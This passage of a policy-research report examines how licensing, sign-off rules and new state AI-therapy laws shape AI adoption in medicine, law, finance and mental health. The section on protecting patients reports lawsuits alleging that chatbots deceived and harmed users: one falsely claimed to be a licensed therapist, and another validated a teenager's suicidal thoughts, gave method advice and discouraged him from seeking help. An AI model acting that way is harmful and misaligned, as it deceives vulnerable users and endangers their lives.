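The argument's first premise, that legal protections slowed digital disintermediation beyond the effect of other causes, holds best for bans on direct sales. Wine prices converged in Virginia after the state lifted its ban, and car makers with dealers still cannot sell direct in most states, though several have tried. Required signatures also slowed online sales of simple products, but small changes in who held the prescription or how it was sent removed much of the effect.

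Entry licences protected middlemen less. They reduced the number of tradespeople on a platform but did not keep the platform out, and stockbrokers' exams did not prevent commission-free trading. A licence that a new firm can get as easily as an old one mainly adds cost. It becomes a serious barrier when the law also requires the licence holder to do the work personally, as with doctors' video calls, or reserves the sale of an unrelated product for licence holders, as Oklahoma did with caskets.

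Laws that reserve certain tasks for licensed professionals affected what companies sold online more than whether they could sell at all, which is why LegalZoom offers documents and leaves the advice to lawyers. It is much less clear that these laws kept the professionals in business, since people in England still pay solicitors for general legal advice even though it is not reserved there. Caps on the number of licenses, such as taxi medallions, protected license owners only until a company found a legal category that the cap did not cover.

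There is too little evidence to judge the effect of ownership limits. Arizona and Utah relaxed theirs only a few years ago, and most of the firms that entered still rely on lawyers to give legal advice.

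## AI as a tool and AI as the decision-maker

Laws that protected middlemen from websites can slow AI only if they also apply to AI, and some clearly do. In the Marketplace interview *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), Vanderbilt law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth described a programmer in Tennessee who sold face-recognition software to schools and hospitals to help them keep out known sex offenders. The state board that licensed alarm installers decided this was close enough to installing an alarm that he needed a licence. Getting one would have taken months. According to Allensworth, he says this effectively shut down his business, because competitors caught up in the meantime.

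A licensed installer could have sold the same software without trouble. The law often treats the same AI system differently depending on who uses it and who makes the decision.

### Three ways into licensed work

AI can enter licensed work in three ways. A professional can use it as a tool, as when a doctor corrects and signs notes that software drafted. It can make the decisions itself, as Utah planned for the last phase of its prescription pilot. Or a customer can ask a general chatbot instead of a professional and act on the answer.

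The six kinds of protection affect these uses very differently.

| Protection | Tool use | Delegation | Self-help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry licence | Allowed | Software cannot hold the licence, so its owner may be practising without one | Customers need no licence to act for themselves |
| Reserved act | Allowed if the professional takes responsibility | Forbidden unless the state waives the rule | Asking is legal; courts have not settled whether answering is |
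| Required sign-off | Allowed; the professional signs | Blocks the last step | Customers can get advice but not the drug or document |
| Ban on direct sales | Dealers may use any software | Keeps the manufacturer's AI from closing the sale | Customers can compare offers but must buy from a dealer |
| Ownership limits | Licence holders choose how far to automate | Stop a technology company from owning the firm | No effect |
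| Cap on providers | Little effect | A driverless taxi may need one of the existing permits | Little effect |

All six laws can restrict delegation, but few restrict tool use. They mostly don't apply to self-help until the customer needs something only a licensed person can supply, such as a prescription.

### What doctors and lawyers use AI for

If licensing slowed every kind of AI use, doctors and lawyers should be among the last to adopt it. They aren't. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of physicians used AI in their practice early this year, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The physicians mostly used AI for paperwork and reading:

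| Use in practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Diagnosis is the use closest to the work the law reserves for doctors, and it comes last in the table. The law can't be the whole reason, since a doctor may lawfully consult software before making a diagnosis. A mistake in a diagnosis is also more dangerous than one in a summary.

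Survey estimates of AI use among lawyers vary with the question asked. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports a rise in AI use from 30% to 62% in two years. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) found that 70% of lawyers at law firms use AI at least once a week, and that the share using it three or more times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year. In June, Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) found that 83% of more than 700 lawyers used AI, and reported that firms were adopting it mainly because of competition. People who care about AI may be more likely to answer such surveys, so the upward trend is more reliable than any single percentage.

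Individual lawyers have adopted AI faster than their firms, according to LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026), which describes a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals. In Texas, the most common reason lawyers gave for not using AI was ethical concerns, cited by 59% of non-users. Professional rules may therefore slow some use of AI tools through lawyers' duties to clients, but those duties could eventually encourage it. Allensworth expects that it will soon be malpractice for a lawyer not to be able to use these tools.

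Among Texas lawyers who use AI, 63% use ChatGPT, the most popular tool, and 30% use the leading specialist legal product. Their clients can use the same chatbot for free. A client who pays a lawyer is buying the lawyer's judgement of the chatbot's answer and someone to hold responsible for it.

### AI that writes the notes

AI scribes are the clearest case of tool use spreading quickly through a licensed profession. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's rollout, describes how the software records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts a note, which the clinician reviews, edits and signs. This required no change to licensing rules. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals using records software from Epic, a major supplier, had adopted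 such a tool.

A hospital's adoption of an AI tool is a poor measure of how often its doctors use it. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a comparison of more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who didn't. Only 32% of the users turned the scribe on for more than half of their visits. They saved three times as much documentation time as the other users, so about two-thirds of users missed much of the benefit even though the law allowed them to use the scribe more.

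In Britain, *Ambient AI in primary care* found that 14% of 1,003 general practitioners were using AI scribes in August 2025. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of 598 were. The samples differ, so the true rise may be smaller. Another 23% in the later survey had stopped using a scribe. Accuracy may be one reason, since 32% of users in the earlier survey said errors occurred often or always, though most were minor.

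### Why radiologists still read the scans

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said it was time to stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, because software would outperform them within five or ten years. Hospitals now can't find enough radiologists. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that some hospitals have had backlogs of more than a month, although the American College of Radiology lists over 500 AI imaging products that the FDA has cleared for sale. Mousa counts more than 700 in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. She reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48% more than in 2015.

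It would be easy to credit the medical licence for this, but Mousa's account points to several other causes.

The FDA clears most imaging software only as an aid to a licensed physician, who must read the scan and sign the report. Software that works alone has to meet a much higher standard, including proof that it will reject images it can't handle. IDx-DR, one of the few products to meet that standard, checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes without a physician looking at the image. It accepts only adults with no earlier diagnosis of such damage, and refers the patient to an eye specialist if the picture is poor. Medical licensing therefore doesn't rule out letting software answer a narrow question on its own.

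Malpractice insurers often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and the insurer Berkley sells a policy with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers fear that one faulty program could injure many patients at once. The maker of IDx-DR addressed this concern by promising to reimburse clinics for harm caused by the software's errors if the clinics follow the FDA label.

In 2001 Medicare began paying radiologists an extra $7 for each screening mammogram they read with software that marked suspicious areas. By 2010 clinicians were using it on about 74% of American mammograms, though one large study had found that clinics using the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancers. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018. The episode suggests that a small fee can spread a tool through a licensed profession whether or not the tool helps, though the software was too primitive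 by today's standards to show much about what current AI can detect.

Many radiology AI products look for one condition in one kind of scan, and their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply the training data. Newer software is broader. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company announcement from November 2026, reports that the FDA gave the designation to a system that drafts radiology reports. The designation speeds up the agency's review but does not permit sales. Even software that read scans perfectly would do only part of a radiologist's job. In a 2012 study, radiologists at three hospitals spent 36% of their time interpreting images, though the share is presumably higher for the many who now read scans from home.

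Demand may also grow as scans get quicker. After hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists at one Vancouver hospital became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans. Nobody lost their job, and Americans' use of imaging rose 60% between 2000 and 2008.

Some hospital executives blame the rules. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in March that he could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if the state allowed it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system*. The software would read every mammogram first, and a radiologist would check only the abnormal ones. Another hospital chief on the same panel said that his system's all-clear was wrong about 3 times in 10,000 for women not at high risk. Roughly 5 in 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, so that rate would miss about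 6% of cancers. Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist, answered that letting AI read scans alone would immediately harm and kill patients.

Repealing New York's rule would not be enough to let the software work alone, because federal law also requires a licensed physician to interpret mammograms. Even without these licensing requirements, the FDA would have to clear the software for that use, and the hospital would need an insurer willing to cover it.

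### Finance: what AI could do and what a bank could use

In *Capable but Not Deployable*, Backman and Makridis (2026) tried to measure the same gap between capability and use across a whole industry. They took 2,199 tasks from 99 finance and insurance occupations in O*NET, the US government's database of what workers do, and had eight frontier AI models score each task several times. They first asked the models only whether AI could do the task, then added the finance industry's working conditions to the prompt, and then named the regulations that apply.

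Feasibility scores fell by about a fifth once the models took into account these constraints on what a firm could actually deploy. All eight models lowered their scores. The fall was largest for regulated jobs that deal with clients, such as lending and financial advice, and smallest for marketing, software and support.

Backman and Makridis then used firms' staffing before ChatGPT's release to estimate how much each listed company depended on constrained tasks. Over the three years after the release, stocks of the half of firms with the larger markdown trailed those of the other half by roughly 25 percentage points, after adjusting for the overall market. The same method found no comparable gap in any three-year period before ChatGPT, and sorting firms by technical exposure alone produced no gap. But ChatGPT's release was a single event, and the firms fall into only a few lines of business,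 so the researchers do not treat the 25-point gap as caused by the constraints.

Their caution seems right. Because the markdown is largest for credit jobs, the firms that did worse probably include many lenders, and several American regional banks failed in the spring of 2023 for reasons that had little to do with AI. The result also counts a little against the idea that legal protection is good for incumbents, since the firms facing the most constraints lost ground.

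A more basic limit is that AI models did the rating, and nobody observed a bank trying to deploy anything. Naming a regulation in the prompt may itself lead a model to lower its score. The eight models probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent experts. They also agreed less with one another once the prompts added finance context, and the markdown depends on those answers. The one-fifth markdown covers confidentiality checks and paperwork as well as licensed sign-off, so it is not the effect of licensing alone.

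### Counting what people actually delegate

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, published in March 2026, measures a job's "observed exposure" to AI based on how people use its Claude models. It starts with an earlier rating of whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. A task scores 1 if the model can do this alone, 0.5 if it needs extra software and 0 otherwise. Anthropic then checks whether Claude's users do the task at work often enough to count. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use that assists a person gets half. A job's observed exposure is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

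Suppose workers in some job spend half their time on a task Claude does by itself, 30% on a task it helps them with, and 20% on a task nobody uses it for. The job's observed exposure would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0, or 65%. If AI helped with every task in a job but automated none, the score would be 50%, so the measure partly separates tool use from delegation.

In theory, AI could speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but Claude covered 33%. Computer programmers had the highest score, 75%, and 30% of all workers scored zero. Anthropic illustrates the gap with prescription renewals. The earlier rating gives its top score to authorising drug refills, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. The law is an obvious explanation, but the measure counts only Claude, so it would miss renewals by another company's system.

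Computing also shows that a gap is weak evidence of licensing barriers, since few of its workers hold a licence, yet the gap is 61 points. Anthropic lists other causes, including the limits of the models, missing software and the need for people to check the work. The feasibility scores may also reflect some legal barriers. For example, Anthropic describes representing a client in court as beyond AI's reach, but a court would not let a chatbot do this however well it argued.

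Observed exposure seems to carry information that feasibility lacks. For every 10 additional points of observed exposure, the government's forecast of an occupation's growth to 2034 is 0.6 points lower. The relationship is slight, and it disappears when Anthropic uses the feasibility rating alone. Backman and Makridis found the same pattern in share prices, which technical exposure did not predict.

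Federal rules for systems that make medical decisions are unsettled. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. The FDA traditionally approves devices while the states license doctors, so a system that does a doctor's job could fall under both federal and state authority.

### Asking a chatbot instead

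Allensworth argues that AI sometimes lets consumers bypass licensed workers altogether. Someone who wants a contract can ask ChatGPT for one. If an unlicensed person drafted it, the bar could order that person to stop, but it is hard to know whom to pursue when a chatbot drafts it. The suits against the makers of legal chatbots have not yet resolved this question.

Health questions are the best-documented use. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, including diet and exercise, every week. A 2024 poll by KFF, an American health-policy research group, found that about one in six adults used chatbots for health information at least once a month.

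Doctors know about only some of their patients' AI use. In the American Medical Association survey, 30% of physicians thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most of their patients told them so. About two-thirds were comfortable with patients asking AI about medicines and side effects, while nearly half would rarely or never want patients to use it to interpret pathology results.

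Legal use is harder to count. There is little evidence apart from the rise in AI-written court filings by people without lawyers, and filings leave out the many people who ask a chatbot about a lease but never go to court.

Disclaimers do little to change this. A notice that the chatbot is not a doctor or lawyer may protect the company, as it does for legal software in Texas, but the user still gets the answer. Chatbots have also largely dropped such notices. Researchers led by Sonali Sharma at Stanford found that the share of chatbots' medical answers with a disclaimer fell from about 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025.

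A chatbot's refusal to answer would make more difference, because it could send the user back to a professional. But the user could also rephrase the question or try another chatbot, so many people would return to professionals only if refusals were common across companies. In October 2025, OpenAI's usage policy barred tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. Some users took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering such questions, but OpenAI said that the chatbot's behaviour had not changed.

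Signature requirements limit self-help more firmly. In most of the United States, someone who learns from a chatbot that they probably have a urinary infection still needs a prescriber to get antibiotics. Self-help therefore replaces professional advice much more easily than documents a professional must sign.

### Who decides and who is paid

The second premise, that the same rules bind AI, holds well for delegation, poorly for tool use and only partly for self-help. Deployment can therefore stall even where usage is very high. If AI drafts every note in a clinic and every contract in a law firm, both will count as full adopters in a survey, but the doctor and the lawyer still make every decision and customers still pay for their time.

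Finance already partly fits this pattern. More than 80% of financial firms have adopted AI to some degree and 52% are experimenting with agents, but so far AI has affected their efficiency and not their business models, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026). To detect a stall there, a researcher would have to count the loans and recommendations that no licensed or accountable person reviewed.

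Professionals can adopt AI without their clients paying less. In the Mass General Brigham study, clinicians who adopted scribes saw slightly more patients and each brought in $167 more a month, which went to the provider. Patients may have gained from easier appointments, but the result is not evidence that visits became cheaper. Likewise, a client who needs a lawyer's advice has to buy it from a lawyer, who can keep some of the savings from AI unless competitors force prices down.

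It may also become less clear what the signature stands for. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that licensing has no way to describe a signed document whose substance did not come from the signer. It proposes a credential that would make holders strictly liable, meaning liable even if they were not careless, for any AI work they sign. Another proposal would certify the working method instead of the person, much as pilots need a separate rating for certain types of aircraft. Strict liability would give signers a strong reason to read what they sign, and perhaps to charge more for it. Physicians already worry about who will answer for AI's mistakes. When the American Medical Association asked them to rank seven regulatory changes that would make them more likely to adopt AI, 31% put clear liability rules first, and no other change had a better average rank.

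## Laws passed after AI arrived: therapy chatbots

Most of the laws that protect middlemen are older than the software they now restrict, and states hardly ever repeal a licence. But people whose trade is under threat can also ask for new protection, and legislators can grant it quickly. In April 2025 no state had a law on AI therapy in force. By October 2026 at least six did, and a forecast that treated the April 2025 count as fixed would have missed all of them.

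States already licensed therapists, but it was unclear whether those laws covered software. In late 2024 the American Psychological Association told the FTC that chatbots might fall outside these laws and argued that the same prohibitions should apply to them, according to *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), a bill analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The new statutes settle this question for therapy, but courts are still considering it for legal advice.

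### What the statutes forbid

The most detailed comparison is *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), which comes from the maker of a mental-health app and is based on the official texts of the laws.

| State | In force | What the law forbids | Maximum penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Selling users' health information; targeting advertisements using what they type | $2,500 |
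| Nevada | July 2025 | Presenting AI as a therapist or doctor; offering AI "specifically programmed" to give mental health care; using it as a school counsellor or in a clinician's direct care | $15,000 |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it; letting AI make treatment decisions, counsel clients or detect emotions | $10,000 |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 | Offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it; letting AI make treatment decisions or set treatment plans | No amount stated |
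| Tennessee | July 2026 | Advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 |

Vermont passed its own version of the Illinois model in June 2026.

An Illinois act allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy and explicitly applies that restriction to therapy delivered through AI. Therapists may still use AI for scheduling and billing, and to transcribe sessions if the client agrees in writing. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that isn't presented as therapy. These exemptions seem to leave room for wellness apps, but a cautious company could easily read the act as banning them, because it defines therapy to include services that "improve" a person's mental health, which is what wellness apps are for.

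Under the wording of Nevada's law, a company may not offer an app that it built specifically to counsel people with depression. ChatGPT can still have much the same conversation with the same person, and its maker can say that it never programmed ChatGPT specifically for therapy. The law also allows self-help products and lets clinicians use AI for administrative work.

Utah allows therapy chatbots and regulates them. The chatbot must tell users that it isn't human before they start, when they return after seven days away, and whenever they ask. A company that files a safety policy with the state gets a legal defence if the state accuses it of breaking the rules.

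### Why the counts disagree

Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The Professions Cloud's *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (2026) lists six states, four of which are also among Moen's six. The three lists include eight states in total, and only Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee are on all three.

Utah is missing from Ruder's list because it regulates therapy chatbots without banning them. Moen left out laws he could not read in an official text, which may explain why Colorado and Maine are missing from his. Therapy chatbot laws may also be confused with laws on "companion" chatbots, which act as a friend or partner. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that the companion laws mostly require companies to tell users they are talking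 to AI, protect minors and respond properly to users in crisis. They also forbid misleading claims about licensed services, but they don't reserve any work for therapists.

Lists of states that restrict AI therapy all include Tennessee, whose law bans only a marketing claim, and omit California, which already forbids AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. A count based on these lists would therefore group Tennessee with Illinois, and California with the states that have done nothing.

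### California's bill

State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 903 in January 2026, under the same name as Illinois's act. The version heard in committee that July would have banned advertising therapy by companion chatbot. Clinicians could have used AI to keep records, track a client's progress and prepare treatment plans for a licensed professional to approve. They could not have used it to detect emotions, to decide how urgently someone needed care or, with one exception, to talk to clients therapeutically. FDA-cleared tools were exempt.

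The state associations of psychologists, of marriage and family therapists and of behavioural health providers co-sponsored the bill with the National Union of Healthcare Workers. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, would support the bill if the legislature amended it, according to its *Bill Analysis* (2026). Opponents included the technology trade group TechNet, the state Chamber of Commerce, the hospitals' association and the California Medical Association.

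The Assembly passed the bill 74–1 and the Senate agreed to the final text 40–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September, but he signed other AI laws that month. One, signed the same day, is meant to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Another, signed earlier in the month, protects minors who use companion chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

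Both votes were well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but California's legislators have not overridden a governor since around 1980. Their two-year session ended in November, so supporters must start again, and a new governor takes office in January 2027. Forecasters therefore have to guess whether the most populous state will enact a bill that nearly every legislator voted for but the governor vetoed.

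### Protecting patients or protecting therapists

Supporters of these laws point to the deaths of chatbot users. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024 after months of intense use of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. His mother's lawsuit alleges that one of its chatbots claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. Another lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated 16-year-old Adam Raine's suicidal thoughts, gave him advice on methods and discouraged him from asking his family for help. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports on a Colorado girl who began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. The courts have yet to decide what part the chatbots played, but legislators could consider the risk serious without a verdict.

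There is also plenty of evidence that therapists wanted to protect their jobs. Senator Padilla said the bill would keep AI from replacing licensed professionals (So 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*). The health workers' union had recently complained to regulators that Kaiser Permanente, a large health provider, used an algorithm to decide how urgently patients needed mental health care, which the bill would have restricted. TechNet objected that the bill put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of screening tools while every county was short of staff. Padilla's office conceded in *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products* that nearly a third of Californians live in an area with too few providers.

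Technology companies have interests too. McQue reports that they are trying to write chatbot safety rules that exempt some of their main products.

The two motives fit different parts of the bill. The ban on chatbots that pose as therapists directly addresses the allegation in the Setzer case. The limits on clinicians' own software have little to do with teenagers confiding in a companion app, though they could protect a patient from a bad triage decision. They also protect therapists from employers who want to employ fewer of them.

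The deaths involved companion and general chatbots, but the strictest laws restrict apps designed for therapy the most. There is some evidence that these apps help. In a two-week study of 70 college students, users of Woebot, which gave scripted replies, reported less depression and anxiety. A Dartmouth team tested Therabot, which generates its own replies, on 210 adults and found larger improvements than among people on a waiting list, although staff monitored the conversations. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, early studies suggest that such apps help about half as much as ordinary therapy. That might still help someone who can't get a therapist a great deal, but most participants had mild or moderate problems, so the studies provide little evidence about people in crisis.

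One way to tell whether a law is meant to protect patients or the trade is to check whether it gives safe software any way to operate legally. SB 903 did, through the FDA exemption. Illinois's act has no such route, so an app that outperformed human therapists in a large trial would still be illegal there unless a therapist conducted the treatment. The act therefore fits the motive of protecting the trade better.

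Researchers could also test whether bills follow local deaths and lawsuits or the strength of local therapists' associations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* lists nearly 100 state chatbot bills this year, possibly enough for a rough comparison. The protectionist reading would be more plausible if, after Illinois passed its law, therapists' fees and waiting lists grew faster there than in neighbouring states and emergency visits for self-harm did not fall. But suicides are rare and Illinois residents can still talk to ChatGPT, so even a useful law might have no visible effect.

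### How the apps responded

Woebot closed its consumer app, which served about 1.5 million people, in the summer of 2025, shortly before Illinois's act took effect. It did so because of the FDA's requirements and competition from chatbots such as ChatGPT, not because of the state laws.

Ash, a therapy app from the start-up Slingshot AI, stopped serving Illinois in response to the state's law and showed people there a message blaming "misguided legislation", the Associated Press reported that autumn. Earkick, which had called its product an AI counsellor, began to call it a chatbot for self-care. Some companies changed nothing while they waited to see how the state would enforce the law.

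Renaming a product may satisfy a law about marketing claims without changing what the chatbot tells its users. Withdrawing the product carries a different risk, because someone in Chicago who loses access to Ash may find a therapist but may also turn to a general chatbot that was not designed for therapy.

### Why states adopted licences from 1870 to 2020

Many trades before therapists asked for a law when competition arrived. Carollo and colleagues studied how more than 250 occupations came under state regulation between 1870 and 2020. They used the statutes to record when each of the 48 contiguous states introduced registration, certification or a licence.

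Their model has a politician who chooses how strict to make each licence so as to maximise

contributions from professional associations + ψ × public welfare

where ψ is the weight the politician puts on the public. An association contributes more for rules that raise its members' pay by more than the rules cost them. The model predicts excessive standards whenever a licence costs association members less than it costs the average worker. That is common, since new licensing laws usually exempt some people already in the trade.

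AI therapy laws are an extreme case. Existing therapists can comply with a rule that only a licensed human may give therapy at almost no cost, while software cannot comply at all. In the model, though, an association also gains from rules that customers value, because those rules raise demand for its members. Therapists could therefore lobby out of self-interest for a law that helps patients, so proof that the law helps would not show that their motives were pure.

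Carollo and colleagues measured the effect of political organisation by comparing states where workers founded professional associations at different times. The study covered nine large occupations that employ about a fifth of today's licensed workers. Within five years of a state association's founding, the chance that the state regulated the occupation rose by more than 20 percentage points. National associations had no direct effect. Some of the rise may reflect workers who founded an association because they were already campaigning for a licence.

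Testing the effect of competition was harder, because workers also move to places where a trade is doing well. The researchers used European immigration before and around the First World War. They predicted how many migrants would enter each occupation in each state, based on where earlier migrants from the same country had settled and what work people from that country did. This removes most of the influence of local conditions. Occupations with more predicted competition were more likely to become regulated.

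Public safety also mattered. States licensed riskier occupations earlier and more often, but licensing later spread to work where the safety argument was weaker, as the model would predict.

More than half of the milder rules, meaning registration and certification, eventually gave way to licensing. Tennessee's law resembles certification, so it could likewise become stricter, like Illinois's. Licensing also tended to spread between neighbouring states, and about a quarter of the occupations studied were first regulated in California, New York or Texas. AI therapy laws have so far started elsewhere, in Utah, Nevada and Illinois, and California's governor rejected one.

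### Which occupations could be next

This history suggests that an occupation is most likely to win new protection from AI if AI competes directly for its customers, the occupation has a strong state association, and people can easily imagine a mistake causing harm. Therapists meet all three conditions, as do lawyers and the pharmacists and nurses who advise patients. New York's pending bill on chatbots may benefit lawyers, and school counsellors have already gained some protection in Nevada.

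Copywriters, illustrators and customer-service staff are at least as exposed to AI as therapists, but they rarely have a state association with a lobbyist, and their mistakes seldom injure anyone. Programmers are well paid and could organise, but many earn their living building the software that a ban would restrict.

Doctors are harder to place because they have powerful associations and their errors can kill, yet the California Medical Association opposed SB 903. Most doctors already use AI, and the bill would have limited how some of them could use it. But Utah's medical board objected when software was going to renew prescriptions without a doctor. A well-organised profession may often resist handing its work to AI while defending its own use of AI as a tool, which would produce laws closer to requiring a professional's sign-off than to banning AI.

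These predictions go beyond the evidence. The immigrants in the historical data could eventually get a licence, and politicians who restricted them did not annoy millions of users. Uber's passengers helped defeat limits on the company, and users of a popular chatbot might do the same.

### Moves in the other direction

Utah wrote its permissive chatbot law after its AI office studied mental-health apps. The office's first sandbox agreement was with ElizaChat, a start-up that planned a chatbot for teenagers. Texas has since created a sandbox, which AI companies can join for up to three years. A sandbox can open a protected trade to AI without the state repealing any law, but it covers only the companies the state admits, and only until the agreement ends.

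Licence reform has mostly helped human workers. In 2019 Arizona made it easier for people licensed in other states to practise there, and many states have followed. An agreement among about 40 states lets psychologists in one see clients in another by video. None of these changes lets software practise, but if they make therapists easier to find, fewer people might turn to chatbots.

The largest threat to the new laws is federal. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked for a proposed federal law that would override state AI laws but leave those on child safety in place. WilmerHale reports that at the end of September 2026,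 while Newsom was deciding on California's bills, the heads of leading AI companies met Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that relies on the industry to regulate itself.

Overriding state AI laws would not necessarily legalise AI therapy. The 2025 House text exempted general laws that treat AI the same as everything else, which would probably have included licensing statutes. In that case, Illinois's ban on unlicensed therapy would have survived even though its ban on AI therapy did not, and a court would have had to decide whether the surviving ban applied to chatbots.

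## Measuring protection and comparing it with AI adoption

At least six American states passed laws on AI therapy in about eighteen months. None of these laws would have changed the usual measures of licensing, because therapists needed a licence both before and after. This is a problem for the argument's third premise, that researchers can measure protection across sectors and places. They can measure how many people hold a licence and how hard it is to get, but they have done much less to measure who must sign, who may sell, and what software may do by itself.

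### Four measures of protection

The simplest measure is the share of workers who hold a licence. The OECD's background paper *Competition and Regulation in the Professions and Occupations* (2024) gives estimates for American states ranging from 12% in South Carolina to 33% in Iowa. These come from a 2013 poll of 9,850 people, fewer than 200 per state on average, so a state's figure could easily be six points too high or too low. Georgia has the lowest share in the Kleiner and Vorotnikov estimates described earlier, but seven states rank below it in the OECD's. Errors this large tend to hide any link between licensing and AI adoption.

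The share also doesn't show which jobs a state licenses. According to the OECD, American states between them license, certify or register over 1,100 jobs, but fewer than 60 are regulated in every state. The European Union has almost 6,000 regulated professions, and only about 600 are regulated in most member countries. A state could therefore have a high share because it licenses many barbers and painters, whose work AI can hardly do.

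Strictness indices measure how hard a licence is to get. One OECD index covers every US state, the Canadian provinces, 15 European countries, Israel, India and South Africa. It scores entry rules for 15 occupations: lawyers, accountants, architects, civil engineers, real-estate agents, nurses, and nine personal-service occupations, such as butchers, plumbers and taxi drivers. Another index, by Hermansen, scores American states on entry rules, training, licence renewal and restrictions on people with criminal records.

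These indices are good at comparing the burden on a person who wants to start work. The 15 occupations leave out doctors, pharmacists, therapists and car dealers, who account for most of the cases where the law has clearly blocked software. The OECD notes that researchers have mostly studied rules on entering a profession and have paid less attention to rules on how its members must work. A rule that a pharmacist must approve each bottle belongs to the less-studied group.

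Some researchers, including those at the Mercatus Center, measure restrictions by counting words such as "shall" and "must" in federal and state regulations. This method covers every industry and is easy to repeat each year, but a duty to display a licence on the wall counts the same as a duty to examine the patient in person. The count also would not have changed when Michigan closed its car market to Tesla by deleting the word "its", or when Utah granted Doctronic a waiver, which left the text of the rules the same.

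The OECD's product market regulation (PMR) indicators rate how much a country's rules restrict competition, from 0 (least restrictive) to 6 (most restrictive). They include separate scores for six professions: lawyers, notaries, accountants, architects, civil engineers and real-estate agents. In 2018, Iceland scored 2.24 for real-estate agents against an OECD average of 0.87, partly because only an authorised agent could own an agency. These scores are more relevant to AI adoption than a count of licences because they cover rules on ownership, fees and advertising as well as entry.

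Vitale and Bitetti (2026), in *Rethinking professional services regulation*, used the PMR data to compare the six professions in fifty countries. They found that licensing is still the most common way to regulate these professions and that strict entry rules are more widespread than restrictions on conduct. They also judged that many countries' rules poorly match the risks of the work, but this doesn't show whether the rules slow AI. A national score is also a problem for forecasting in the United States, because it can't distinguish Texas, where legal software is lawful if it carries a warning, from New York.

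| Measure | What it records | What it misses for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed share of workers | How many people hold a licence | Which tasks the licence reserves; rules that protect firms |
| Strictness indices | Exams, fees, training and other entry conditions | Required sign-offs; most of medicine; franchise laws |
| Counts of restrictive words | The volume of regulation | How much each rule matters; waivers |
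| PMR scores for professions | Entry, ownership, fees and advertising in six professions | Health professions; car dealers; differences between US states |

Researchers could fill these gaps, since they have already read and classified every state's franchise laws. They could do the same for AI by recording, for each state and each task in an occupation, whether software may complete the task alone, needs a licensed person's signature, or may not do it at all.

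Such a list would take a lot of work to make and would go out of date quickly. It would also involve judgement, since courts have not decided whether a chatbot that answers a legal question is practising law. But it would separate cases that the existing measures treat as the same. All prescribers hold licences, so a licence count scores starting a new drug the same as renewing an old one, even though Utah allows its pilot to do only renewals.

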